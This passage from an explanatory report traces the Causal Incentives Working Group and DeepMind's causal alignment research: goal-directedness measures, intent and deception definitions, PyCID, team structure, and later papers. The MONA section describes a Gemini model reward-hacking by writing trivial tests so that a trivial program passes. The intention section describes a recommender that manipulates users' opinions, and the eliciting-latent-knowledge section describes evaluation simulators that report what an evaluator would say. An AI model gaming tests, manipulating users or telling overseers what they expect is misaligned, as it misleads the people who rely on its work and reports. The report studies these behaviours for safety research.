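They started instead from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a given utility with some level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision D with *n* options,

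$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D\mid pa_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where π is the system's actual policy, *pa*<sub>D</sub> is what it observes, and π′ ranges over the predicted policies for every level of competence.

Suppose a mouse can see which way the cheese lies and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance that the mouse runs towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50. For a random guess between two directions, the average is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

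The measure is consistent with the group's earlier results. A system scores zero for any utility that its decisions cannot affect, just as it cannot have an instrumental control incentive on a variable it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a decision can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. For example, an agent that pursues a goal for next week must also show signs of pursuing something tomorrow.

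The researchers tested the measure on a simulated grid of 40 squares, where an agent tries to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. The score for the intended goal fell towards zero as they made the agent act more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success then gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they let an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, which are a harder target than the whole area.

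The result depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any fully predictable system can get the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would not be informative. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that experiments like those in *Discovering Agents* might solve this by showing which goals still predict behaviour when circumstances change, although they had left the rule nodes out of this project.

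Everitt co-wrote all four of these papers and could have brought the idea from one to the next, but mechanised graphs also appear in the paper on players who forget, which he did not co-write. Fox, its first author, uses them in his thesis to show when a player is absent-minded, meaning it cannot tell whether it has already made a decision. Two of an absent-minded player's decisions share a single rule node.

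### Intention and deception

Another line of work began with the structural causal influence model from the AAAI paper. In his thesis, Carey lists several later uses of the model, including studies of unfairness, studies of deception, and his own work on shutting systems down.

These subjects require a concept of intention as well as incentive. An agent has an incentive to influence something if doing so would matter to its utility, and it intends that influence if the influence is the reason for its choice. Carey's definition of intent compares the chosen policy with a worse alternative. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if the alternative would have been at least as good had the variable taken the value it takes under the chosen policy.

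The invented recommender from earlier shows the difference between having an incentive and intending something. Its slanted post earns 6 and its neutral post earns 4. If the neutral post changed opinions as the slanted one does, it would earn 7. The recommender would then have no reason to prefer the slanted post, so it intends to change the user's opinion. If the cost of the slanted post rises to 4, the recommender shows the neutral post. It still has an incentive to influence the user's opinion, but it no longer intends to.

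Ward and colleagues used these ideas in two papers. According to the group's website, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* gives formal definitions of intent and deception, tests that use only the diagram, and experiments with reinforcement learning and language models. *The Reasons that Agents Act* connects intent in causal models with a behavioural description that researchers can apply to language models. Carey calls it a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive. This is useful because few designers have a causal diagram of what a language model is trying to do, but they can observe how it responds.

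The definition also helped to organize work that began elsewhere. According to Carey, the 2022 paper he had mentioned in his online comment, which he wrote with Sebastian Farquhar and Everitt, described a range of safety concerns in one way, as incentives to influence a "delicate" part of the environment, such as users' preferences or a system's training data. It also described several proposed solutions as objectives that reward a system for only some of its effects. Carey was writing about his own work, but his account matches the aim he had set out before the paper appeared.

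### Software

PyCID is the group's Python library for analyzing causal influence diagrams with one or more agents. James Fox, Everitt, Carey, Eric Langlois, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge described it in a 2021 paper for SciPy, a conference on scientific computing in Python. They built it on pgmpy, a library for probabilistic graphs. Users can create and draw diagrams and compute a game's equilibria.

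A diagram can make equilibria easier to compute than the usual game tree, which has a separate branch for every sequence of events. In the job-market game, the firm's one choice appears at four points in the tree but only once in the diagram. A diagram can also show which parts of a game the program can solve separately. If a game has ten yes-or-no decisions that do not affect one another, the program can compare 20 options instead of 1,024 combinations. Fox reports that, in the best case, this approach finds an equilibrium exponentially faster than searching the tree.

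However, Fox also proved that even checking whether an agent has a better policy is intractable in general. He concluded that such diagrams suit problems with few decisions and a structure close to a tree, with few loops of connected variables.

The library was more useful for the research on games than for the group's other work. Hammond and colleagues used a later version and said the 2021 paper implemented many of their concepts without the theory. Fox used the library in his thesis. MacDermott and colleagues published separate code for measuring goal-directedness, and *Discovering Agents* and the paper on decision theories rely on worked examples and proofs. So the shared definitions connected more of the projects than the shared software did.

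The group's website also offers a package for drawing influence diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system most researchers in the field use for papers. With it, researchers can easily draw decisions, utilities and chance nodes in a consistent style. Notation still varied. Fox and Hammond used one Greek letter for decision rules and another for other rules, while Kenton and MacDermott put a wavy line over the variable's own letter. Readers who knew the definition could easily translate between the two.

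### Stated limits, and the choice of problems

In his thesis, Carey judged that the framework had made safety problems clearer and better organized, but had only partly succeeded in influencing the design of real systems. Few researchers had tried to turn its concepts into practical specifications, and it was too early to know how well those attempts would work.

He thought one reason was that the graphical tests require knowledge that designers often lack. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, designers would need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how users' preferences change naturally. Most advanced systems have no explicit causal model, and the data may be expensive.

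Carey did not think Richens and Everitt's proof about adaptable agents removed this difficulty, because real systems are not general enough for the proof to apply fully. Any causal knowledge they do have may be spread across millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily find or change it. Redesigning a system to remove an incentive may also make it perform worse.

Carey also considered it a problem that the tests could not measure how strong an incentive is. His research on shutdown had led him to conditions that depend on exactly how a system responds to an instruction. He advised researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for uses.

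There are signs that the shared notation also narrowed the group's choice of problems. It suits questions about whether an influence exists, in small models with known variables and agents that choose optimally. Many of the group's examples have this form, and two of the four papers on games, agents, decision theories and goals use a mouse looking for cheese. Carey's example of a question that fits less well is how to get AI systems to explain their decisions. A diagram can show which observations affect an optimal decision, but not whether the system can explain its reasons.

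But members also changed the framework when a problem required it. MacDermott and colleagues dropped the rule nodes to get a graded measure. In their paper on decision theories, they used graphs that are not influence diagrams because they needed to assign probabilities to the agent's own decision. Ward and colleagues added a behavioural test to study language models.

The papers on the group's website cannot show whether members also worked outside the shared framework, because a project that did not fit it would probably not appear there. Fox's list of publications is a better check. During his doctorate, he also co-wrote a paper with David Hyland, another member of the group, on how learning systems can discover the structure of a task, and worked on a voting method in which each extra vote costs more. Neither paper appears on the group's website, so at least some members kept working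 on problems outside the framework.

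## How did the group relate to DeepMind's own safety team?

Tom Everitt led a small team of DeepMind employees working on causal models. At the same time, he was the contact for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which anyone working on a related topic could ask to join.

The group cannot have been a team of DeepMind staff, because eleven of the thirteen people on each of its membership slides worked or studied elsewhere. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a profile from an outside overview of AI safety research, nevertheless lists it among the company's safety teams. Everitt's wording may have encouraged this. On Bluesky, Everitt (2025) described himself in the same line as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and as the group's leader.

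### Who was on the DeepMind team?

The notice for Everitt's August 2022 talk at UCL describes him as a senior researcher "leading a small team on causal approaches to AGI safety" and names nobody else. By 2023, Everitt was leading this work as one of several projects in DeepMind's alignment team, which Rohin Shah led.

Jon Richens is the most likely other member. He described himself on the forum mirror GreaterWrong as a research scientist on the alignment team. He and Everitt wrote four papers together between 2022 and 2025, and they are the only two DeepMind employees on the group's slides.

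Alexis Bellot is a less certain case. He joined DeepMind in May 2022, three months before the notice, and his CV says he works there on causality, safety and the alignment of AI systems. He co-wrote two papers with Richens and Everitt in 2025, but his CV does not mention a team, and he is on neither of the group's slides. He knew some of its members' work from his time as a visiting researcher at Imperial in 2023 and 2024, when Ward and MacDermott were students there. His website listed open projects on AI safety and causality and invited readers to contact him, much as the group did.

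| Person at DeepMind | Connection to the causal work | On the group's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Led the small team | Yes |
| Jon Richens | On the alignment team, co-wrote four papers with Everitt | Yes |
| Alexis Bellot | Worked on causality and safety, co-wrote two papers with Everitt | No |
| Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar, Sebastian Farquhar | Co-wrote *Discovering Agents* | No |

Co-writing a paper does not make someone a member of a team, so the last row lists only possible members. Everitt's team and the group probably shared two members, Everitt and Richens.

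### How the safety team described the work

In 2024, DeepMind's main team working on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or its future, had 30 to 50 people, depending on how one defines the team. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarized the team's recent research and named three "big bets": helping people supervise AI systems that may know more than they do, testing whether models could cause severe harm, and working out how neural networks compute their answers.

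Causal research was not one of the three, but it had its own section, "Causal Alignment", where Shah and colleagues called it "a long-running stream of research in our team". They credited it with the method for recognizing agents and the proof that robust agents learn causal models. They also wrote that it informed ways of making AI safer by managing an agent's incentives, such as rewarding a system for each step of its work, and that it could help researchers design checks on whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods.

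In a different part of the summary, on collaborations, Shah and colleagues wrote that the team did much of its work on causal incentives with members of the group. They gave the papers on intention, deception and decision theories as examples. Doctoral students at Imperial were first authors on all three. DeepMind's safety researchers therefore regarded causal alignment as their own research and the group as outside collaborators.

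Two years later the team had changed its priorities. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that it was "fully in the midgame" and now concentrated on getting its methods into production. It had previously preferred conceptual approaches that might work even for AI far more capable than people, and had avoided working on the immediate needs of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Shah and Farquhar explained the change by arguing that today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for alignment progress to carry over, that decisions made now may affect later systems, and that Gemini models might themselves soon drive AI research.

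The 2026 summary still had a "Causal Alignment" section, but it had shrunk from eight sentences to four and came last of the seven research areas. None of the summary's three highlights came from it. Its subject had also moved from managing incentives to what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Shah and Farquhar cited one theoretical paper and mentioned new methods for measuring how strongly language models pursue goals. They hoped to develop both into practical tools.

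They did not mention the group. This doesn't prove that the collaboration had ended, because their text also doesn't name the more than 70 pieces of outside work that they said the team had advised in two years.

### The path test in a DeepMind training method

The group's results entered DeepMind's own research most clearly in work on reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied multi-step hacks in *MONA*, where an early action sets up a later reward. All seven authors worked at DeepMind. Everitt was not one of them, but Farquhar had co-written two papers on the group's list.

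In one of their experiments, a version of Gemini wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem well. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its reward went up, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

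MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase all the rewards that follow. MONA trains it to increase only the immediate reward and an approval score, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the two objectives for action number *i* out of *T* are

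$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval.

Suppose any correct set of tests earns a reward of 1, and the program written afterwards earns 10 with trivial tests and 7 with varied ones. An ordinary learner gets 11 for trivial tests and 8 for varied ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's reward doesn't affect the choice of tests. If the overseer adds an approval reward of 2 for varied tests and none for trivial ones, varied tests earn 3 and trivial tests earn 1.

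Farquhar and colleagues stated the general point as a theorem about instrumental control incentives. Write *a<sub>i</sub>* for the action and *s<sub>i</sub>* for the state of the environment that it produces. When choosing *a<sub>i</sub>*, the theorem holds that:

- an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state from *s<sub>i</sub>* to *s<sub>T</sub>* and every reward from *r<sub>i</sub>* to *r<sub>T</sub>*;
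- a MONA agent has one on *s<sub>i</sub>* and on its own immediate reward and approval, but on none of the later states or rewards.

The proof uses the path test from the AAAI paper by Everitt and colleagues, which allows an incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. For an ordinary agent, every reward is a utility node, and there is a path to each one:

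$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

Every later state and reward lies on such a path. For a MONA agent, the only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval, and *s<sub>i</sub>* leads directly to both. The action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to anything the agent is trained to increase.

The theorem's claim that a path implies an incentive is slightly too strong, because a path only makes an incentive possible. The safety argument depends on the claim that there is no incentive without a path, which the proof does establish. Farquhar and colleagues also informally explained a control incentive as a gain from controlling a variable directly, which is closer to the older concept of value of control, but their proof uses the right test.

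The diagram also shows how the protection could fail. If the overseer waits to see what happens and bases the approval on the outcome, arrows run from later states to the approval, and the incentive returns. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can indeed reappear when approval depends on outcomes.

MONA agents still have an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving a bad action. They might also stumble into a multi-step hack if an action with a high immediate reward happens to set one up. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that shorter-sighted training always finds fewer hacks. In a small counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. MONA agents also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand, so the researchers advised against using MONA on the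 systems of the time.

In their 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar classed MONA as work on supervising powerful AI systems rather than on causal alignment. So researchers elsewhere in the safety team had applied a result from Everitt's line of work to a problem of their own.

### Papers on world models

DeepMind staff also continued the causal theory themselves, building on the 2024 result that robust agents learn causal models. Richens and Everitt illustrated that result with a medical assistant that learns to diagnose patients who take painkillers when they feel ill. It then meets a patient who was prescribed daily painkillers for recurring headaches. If it treats the painkillers as a sign of a new illness, its diagnosis may be wrong. To avoid that mistake, it needs to know what causes people to take painkillers.

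Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked a related question in *General agents contain world models*, about an agent that stays in one environment but can achieve many different goals. ML Anthology lists the version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as "General Agents Need World Models", by Richens, Everitt and David Abel. Bellot is a fourth author on the other version. All four worked at DeepMind.

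The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can question such an agent can estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most

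$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Their method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to repeat an action 100 times from the same state and commit to getting a certain result either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. It cannot change the odds, so a competent agent commits to the more likely goal. Its choice shows whether it behaves as if the probability of that result were above or below about 30%. Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows the estimate. The method requires only the agent's choices, not access to its internal workings.

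The formula also limits how large the model's error can be. If the true probability is 50% and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 10 percentage points, falling to 5 points for goals of up to 201 steps. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at 51 steps, the limit is 14 points. But if the true probability is 1%, the limit for a perfect agent at 51 steps is 2 points, twice the probability itself, so even a capable agent may know little about rare events.

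In experiments, the average error fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, and the method recovered accurate models from agents that were much less competent than the theorem assumes. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that only pursue immediate goals, because the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

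The result requires less of the agent than the 2024 theorem did, and it also proves less. The 2024 theorem showed that if an agent can cope with changes to how its environment works, its decisions reveal a causal graph. The new result covers agents that can pursue many goals in an unchanging environment, and their decisions reveal only what their actions lead to. Everitt wrote on Bluesky that an agent does not need as much causal knowledge to generalize across tasks.

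In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a second ICML paper by DeepMind staff, Bellot, Richens and Everitt looked at the same relationship from the observer's side. They asked whether an AI system's behaviour in the environment where people observe it predicts what it will do somewhere new. They assumed that the system has a world model, citing the 2024 theorem as one reason to expect this of capable systems, and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the observed environment.

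Their example is another medical AI, which chooses between two treatments. The patient's outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is at a healthy level in 40% of patients. The AI then starts treating patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues constructed two world models that fit everything the AI has done and seen so far but disagree about these new patients:

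| Situation | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. An observer who has seen only the original patients cannot tell which model the AI has.

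Sometimes an observer can at least rule out one decision. In the simplest case, where outcomes are good or bad and the AI has no other information about the patient, Bellot and colleagues' condition for ruling out a decision *d*\* when a variable is forced to the value *z* is that some other decision *d* satisfies

$$P_d(\text{good}, z) + P_{d^*}(\text{bad}, z) > 1$$

where both probabilities come from the original environment. The reasoning is that the change makes no difference to patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, while anything could happen to the others. In the worst case for *d*, all the others do badly under *d* and well under *d*\*. In the example, treatment 1 gave 40% of patients both healthy blood pressure and a good outcome, and treatment 0 gave 20% healthy blood pressure and a bad one. These add up to 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. With only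 40% of patients at a healthy level, the sum could never have been more than 0.8.

The same uncertainty applies to whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful, which Bellot and colleagues proved that behaviour alone cannot settle. This is consistent with the paper on general agents because the observers in the two papers have different evidence. Richens and colleagues let the questioner set the agent any of a large range of goals, while Bellot and colleagues' observer watches the system pursue one objective in one environment. Safety testers usually have more evidence than that observer but less than the questioner.

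No student or outside academic wrote any of these papers, but members of the group helped with the 2024 one. In it, Richens and Everitt thanked Damiano Fornasiere, James Fox and Matt MacDermott, as well as Bellot, for discussions and comments.

### What each side supplied

DeepMind paid the salaries of Everitt and Richens, which let them work on one line of research for years. It also gave its staff access to problems that arise in building large AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues could run reinforcement learning on a Gemini model, using a procedure whose details they could not publish. There is no sign that students got this kind of access through the group, and most of their own papers needed little more than theory and small simulations. The students probably picked up Everitt's sense of which questions mattered to a laboratory.

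The universities provided the students' time and formal supervision. DeepMind contributed Everitt's time to the three student papers that Shah and colleagues cited in 2024, and its safety team could then report the papers as part of its collaborative work.

### A laboratory team and an open group compared

| Question | DeepMind's safety team | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities? | Its leaders, although researchers propose projects | Members, with their supervisors and co-authors |
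| Who can publish? | Staff, but some work stays inside the company | Members, with their co-authors |
| Who can leave? | Staff, by changing team or employer | Anyone, by no longer coming |

Researchers on the DeepMind team generally chose their own projects, but they had to find enough colleagues to do the work and persuade Shah that it would reduce risk. By 2025, he favoured research that DeepMind would eventually want to use or that needed a large laboratory's resources. For other important work, he was more likely to suggest outside collaboration. Much of the group's theory did not need such resources, so it suited outside collaboration, although Everitt and Carey had founded the group years earlier.

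The team's leaders could also end a line of research. In 2024, Shah and colleagues reported that they would stop working on a project on how neural networks learn. By 2026, the team had moved most of its interpretability research away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a network, after mostly disappointing results. Nobody in the working group had this authority over other members. But students' projects had to fit into a doctorate, which for a time left the group little room for work on safety problems themselves.

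Work done inside the company was less certain to be published. Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that the team had not published its recent experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, or most of its work on protections against severe risks. Members of the group could publish without a DeepMind author, as Fox and his colleagues did with their paper on players who forget. Many of the group's papers did have a DeepMind author, and neither the papers nor the team's summaries describe what approval the company required for them.

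A student could leave the group without losing their doctoral place or income, while a DeepMind researcher who left the safety team would need a new post. This freedom made shared work harder because nobody could assign a member to finish the group's series of blog posts.

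## What continued after the first students graduated?

By 2026, most of the students who wrote the group's early papers had moved on to other jobs, mainly at organisations that work on AI safety. Some were still writing papers with one another or with Everitt, and researchers who do not appear on the group's membership slides were extending its results. It is less clear whether the group itself still met.

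### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff.

FHI's closure had little visible effect on the group. Carey had left the institute's staff in 2022, and neither his doctoral place nor his funding depended on it. Three weeks later, when Everitt presented his paper with Richens, his slide still listed Carey, Fox, Hammond and Hyland under Oxford.

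### Where the members went

| Person | Doctoral university | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Langlois | Toronto | Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company |
| Ryan Carey | Oxford | Optiver, a trading firm, then research manager at MATS |
| James Fox | Oxford | London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre and shared workspace |
| Lewis Hammond | Oxford | Research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI |
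| Francis Rhys Ward | Imperial College London | Several safety organisations, then director of Arrow, a London non-profit |
| Matt MacDermott | Imperial College London | LawZero, then Coefficient Giving |
| Damiano Fornasiere | Barcelona | Mila, a Quebec research institute, then LawZero |

Langlois left first. He joined Sanctuary AI in October 2022 and finished his doctorate that December, according to *Eric Langlois*, a profile on The Org, a website of company charts. Carey is interested in AI safety theory and in measuring AI progress, according to his MATS profile. Hammond may not have graduated. In November 2026, *Team*, the staff page of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, still listed him as an Oxford doctoral candidate.

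Three of the seven have worked at LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. MacDermott was a research scientist there until January 2026, when he became an associate program officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving. That grant-maker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded Carey's doctorate. Ward's MATS profile lists LawZero, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety organisation Redwood Research among his earlier employers.

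Fornasiere did his AI safety work outside his doctorate. He wrote his thesis on algebraic logic under two supervisors in Barcelona, and separately took part in MATS, where Everitt, Richens and their DeepMind colleague Victoria Krakovna mentored him. He now offers research projects to MATS participants himself, according to MATS's *Damiano Fornasiere*, as does Ward.

None of the seven went on to a job at DeepMind, and few seem to work mainly on causal diagrams. MacDermott helps award grants, Carey manages other people's research, and Ward's interests include training models to misbehave deliberately so that researchers can study them. The remaining ties come from a few shared employers and training programmes, as well as from papers.

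### Does the group still meet?

The evidence that the Causal Incentives Working Group was still active comes from 2025. Its website still had an invitation to newcomers in April, and Everitt (2025) still described himself as leading the group in a copy of his Bluesky profile from November. Neither shows that people were meeting regularly, since an invitation or a profile can stay online long after it stops being accurate.

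The website lists no papers after 2024, but members kept publishing. Cristina Garbacea, who joined between the dates of the two membership slides, co-wrote a paper with Everitt, Richens and others in 2025. They used short subtasks to estimate a language model's abilities, then checked whether it used them on a longer task. Everitt reported that models often failed to do so, and that newer models were often more goal-directed.

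No such evidence is available for 2026. That year, however, several members published papers that used the group's definitions.

### Honest answers to questions nobody can check

Ward, Everitt and Richens, who appear on the group's slides, worked on *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) with Korbinian Friedl of the London School of Economics and Paul Rapoport, an independent researcher, who do not. They studied how to train an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had posed this problem in 2021 without a formal definition.

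One example is an AI weather reporter that sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and must say whether the sun was shining. The developers see the same measurements but not the sunshine, so they cannot reward an answer for matching it. The causal influence diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, but none from sunshine to the utility.

Friedl and colleagues called an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Formally, the answer *y* to a question about Y is honest if

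$$\Pr_{A}(Y=y\mid pa_D)\;\ge\;\Pr_{A}(Y=\hat y\mid pa_D)\quad\text{for every alternative } \hat y$$

where Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability in the agent's own model of the world and *pa*<sub>D</sub> is what it observes. The two can differ. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules an accurate linesman because he wrongly believes that the linesman has taken a bribe.

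The first referee lacks information and the second has a bad model. If an agent has neither problem, its honest answers are the true ones. Friedl and colleagues proved this using Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents. This suggests the simple training method of rewarding true answers.

The difficulty is that developers can only reward answers they judge to be true. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right. An AI system trained on these labels might learn to say whether a program is correct, or it might learn to say what the engineer would say. Both policies score perfectly. If the system then meets 100 programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first policy would flag them and the second would pass them all. (The numbers are invented, but the example is theirs.)

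They proved two results about this second policy, which they called an evaluation simulator:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator.

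The second result is the impossibility theorem of the title, and much of it follows from the assumption of indifference. If two policies earn the same reward throughout training and nothing else favours either, no one can guarantee which will emerge. The theorem does not establish that dishonest systems are likely. A method could avoid this result by favouring honest systems on other grounds, for example by inspecting a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues recommended such inspection as a subject for future experiments but offered no solution themselves. They also assumed that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, an assumption that a reader of the group's 2023 blog posts had objected to.

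They wrote that their results also apply to systems that answer questions without pursuing goals, such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a safer kind of AI. MacDermott and Fornasiere, two other members of the group, co-wrote that proposal. The designers of Scientist AI would need to solve the problem that these results identified.

### When several agents act as one

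*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) took up a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had left open in *Discovering Agents* about actor-critic algorithms, a common type of reinforcement learning with two parts. The actor chooses an action, which changes the state of the environment and produces a reward. The critic predicts the reward from the action. The actor is trained to get a high prediction, while the critic is trained to predict accurately.

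Neither the actor nor the critic has an instrumental control incentive on the state under the group's path test. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, which depends on the action but not on the state that follows. The critic affects its own utility only through its predictions. Yet the whole system learns to steer the environment towards states with high rewards. Kenton and colleagues had suggested redrawing the diagram with a single agent whose utility is the reward, but did not argue for it.

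Jørgensen and colleagues supplied one. They asked when a simple model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Their condition is that it should not matter whether someone makes a change in the detailed model and then translates the outcome, or translates the change first and makes it in the simple model. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{P}^{\text{detailed}}_{\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big)=\mathbb{P}^{\text{simple}}_{\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

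where *y* is a change to the rules of the detailed model, ω translates changes, τ translates the values of the variables V, and V* are the variables of the simple model. They proved that the single-agent diagram meets this condition for the actor-critic system. If an action's reward falls, for instance, the critic lowers its prediction and the actor switches to a better action, just as one agent pursuing the reward would.

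Anything can count as pursuing a goal if every outcome satisfies that goal equally well, so Jørgensen and colleagues called an agent "non-trivial" only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts. They proved that parts which never adapt cannot together form a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model keeps every distinction in what the supposed agent observes.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen gains from the country's own pollution but loses from the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether treating each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. Its utility had the form

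$$U_c = A_c\,q_c - B_c\,q_c^2 - D_c\,Q^2$$

where *q<sub>c</sub>* is the country's pollution and Q is the world total. If every country responds optimally to the others, then

$$Q=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_c A_c/B_c}{1+\sum_c D_c/B_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_c=\frac{A_c}{2B_c}-\frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two identical countries have A = 4, B = 1 and D = 1. Each pollutes 0.67, for a total of 1.33. If a campaign lowers A to 2 in one country, that country's pollution falls to 0 and the other's rises to 1, because the total is now smaller and each extra unit does less harm. An observer can predict this without modelling any citizens.

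The simulation's results depended on the voting method:

| Voting method | Error when modelling countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves: the country picks the level its citizens value most in total, and voters pay for losses they cause others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median: the country adopts the middle proposal | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator: one citizen, chosen by chance, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

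The first result is nearly guaranteed, because this voting method maximizes the sum of citizens' utilities, and that sum has exactly the form that the researchers assumed for countries. The median result is more informative, because nothing in that voting method ensures that such a function exists. Under a random dictator, the model did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. All three results come from a deliberately simple simulation, so they illustrate the method but don't show that real countries behave this way.

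The paper uses the causal games and rule nodes from Hammond's earlier work, with some changes, such as not drawing utilities as nodes. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, their utilities are logically linked, and an arrow between them would wrongly suggest that one causes the other.

Hammond is the only author from the group. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and Sebastian Weichwald work in Copenhagen, and Jørgensen began the project during a fellowship with Pivotal Research, a training programme. Neither they nor the seven people thanked in the acknowledgements are on the group's slides. The work reached new people through Hammond, and the group's meetings seem to have played no part.

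### Decision models that fit together

Sebastian Benthall, who was on both slides but had no paper on the group's website, brought the group's models into economics. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) starts from the structural causal influence model, the version of the group's diagrams with exact rules for every variable except decisions. It adds limits on what an agent may choose, such as a budget, and allows some variables to have no rule, so that another model can connect to them.

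Their first example is a consumer who lives for two periods. Whatever the consumer does not spend in the first period earns interest and can be spent in the second. The savings form a "bridge" between two smaller models. An economist can work out the best second-period choice for each possible amount of savings, then use the answers to solve the first period.

The bridge must include everything from the first period that matters later. If people who spent a lot in the first period get less enjoyment from the same spending in the second, because they have grown used to it, the bridge must include past spending as well as savings. Benthall and Lujan proved that a problem splits in this way if the bridge affects later utility only through later decisions and what the agent sees when making them. With 1,000 possible policies in each period and ten values of the bridge, solving the parts in order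 takes about 11,000 steps, compared with a million for checking every combination.

They then let such a model repeat over time, with a variable discount on future utility. They can also represent an agent's memory in the model, with costs and limits, instead of assuming that the agent always forms rational beliefs. This addresses a weakness that Everitt and colleagues had listed in the AAAI paper. The new model covers only one agent so far.

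Benthall and Lujan cited PyCID but wrote their own software, scikit-agent. Lujan, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, is not listed on the group's slides. Their paper is for people who simulate economic policy and computing systems, most of whom would have had no reason to read the group's work on AI safety.

### Results in other hands

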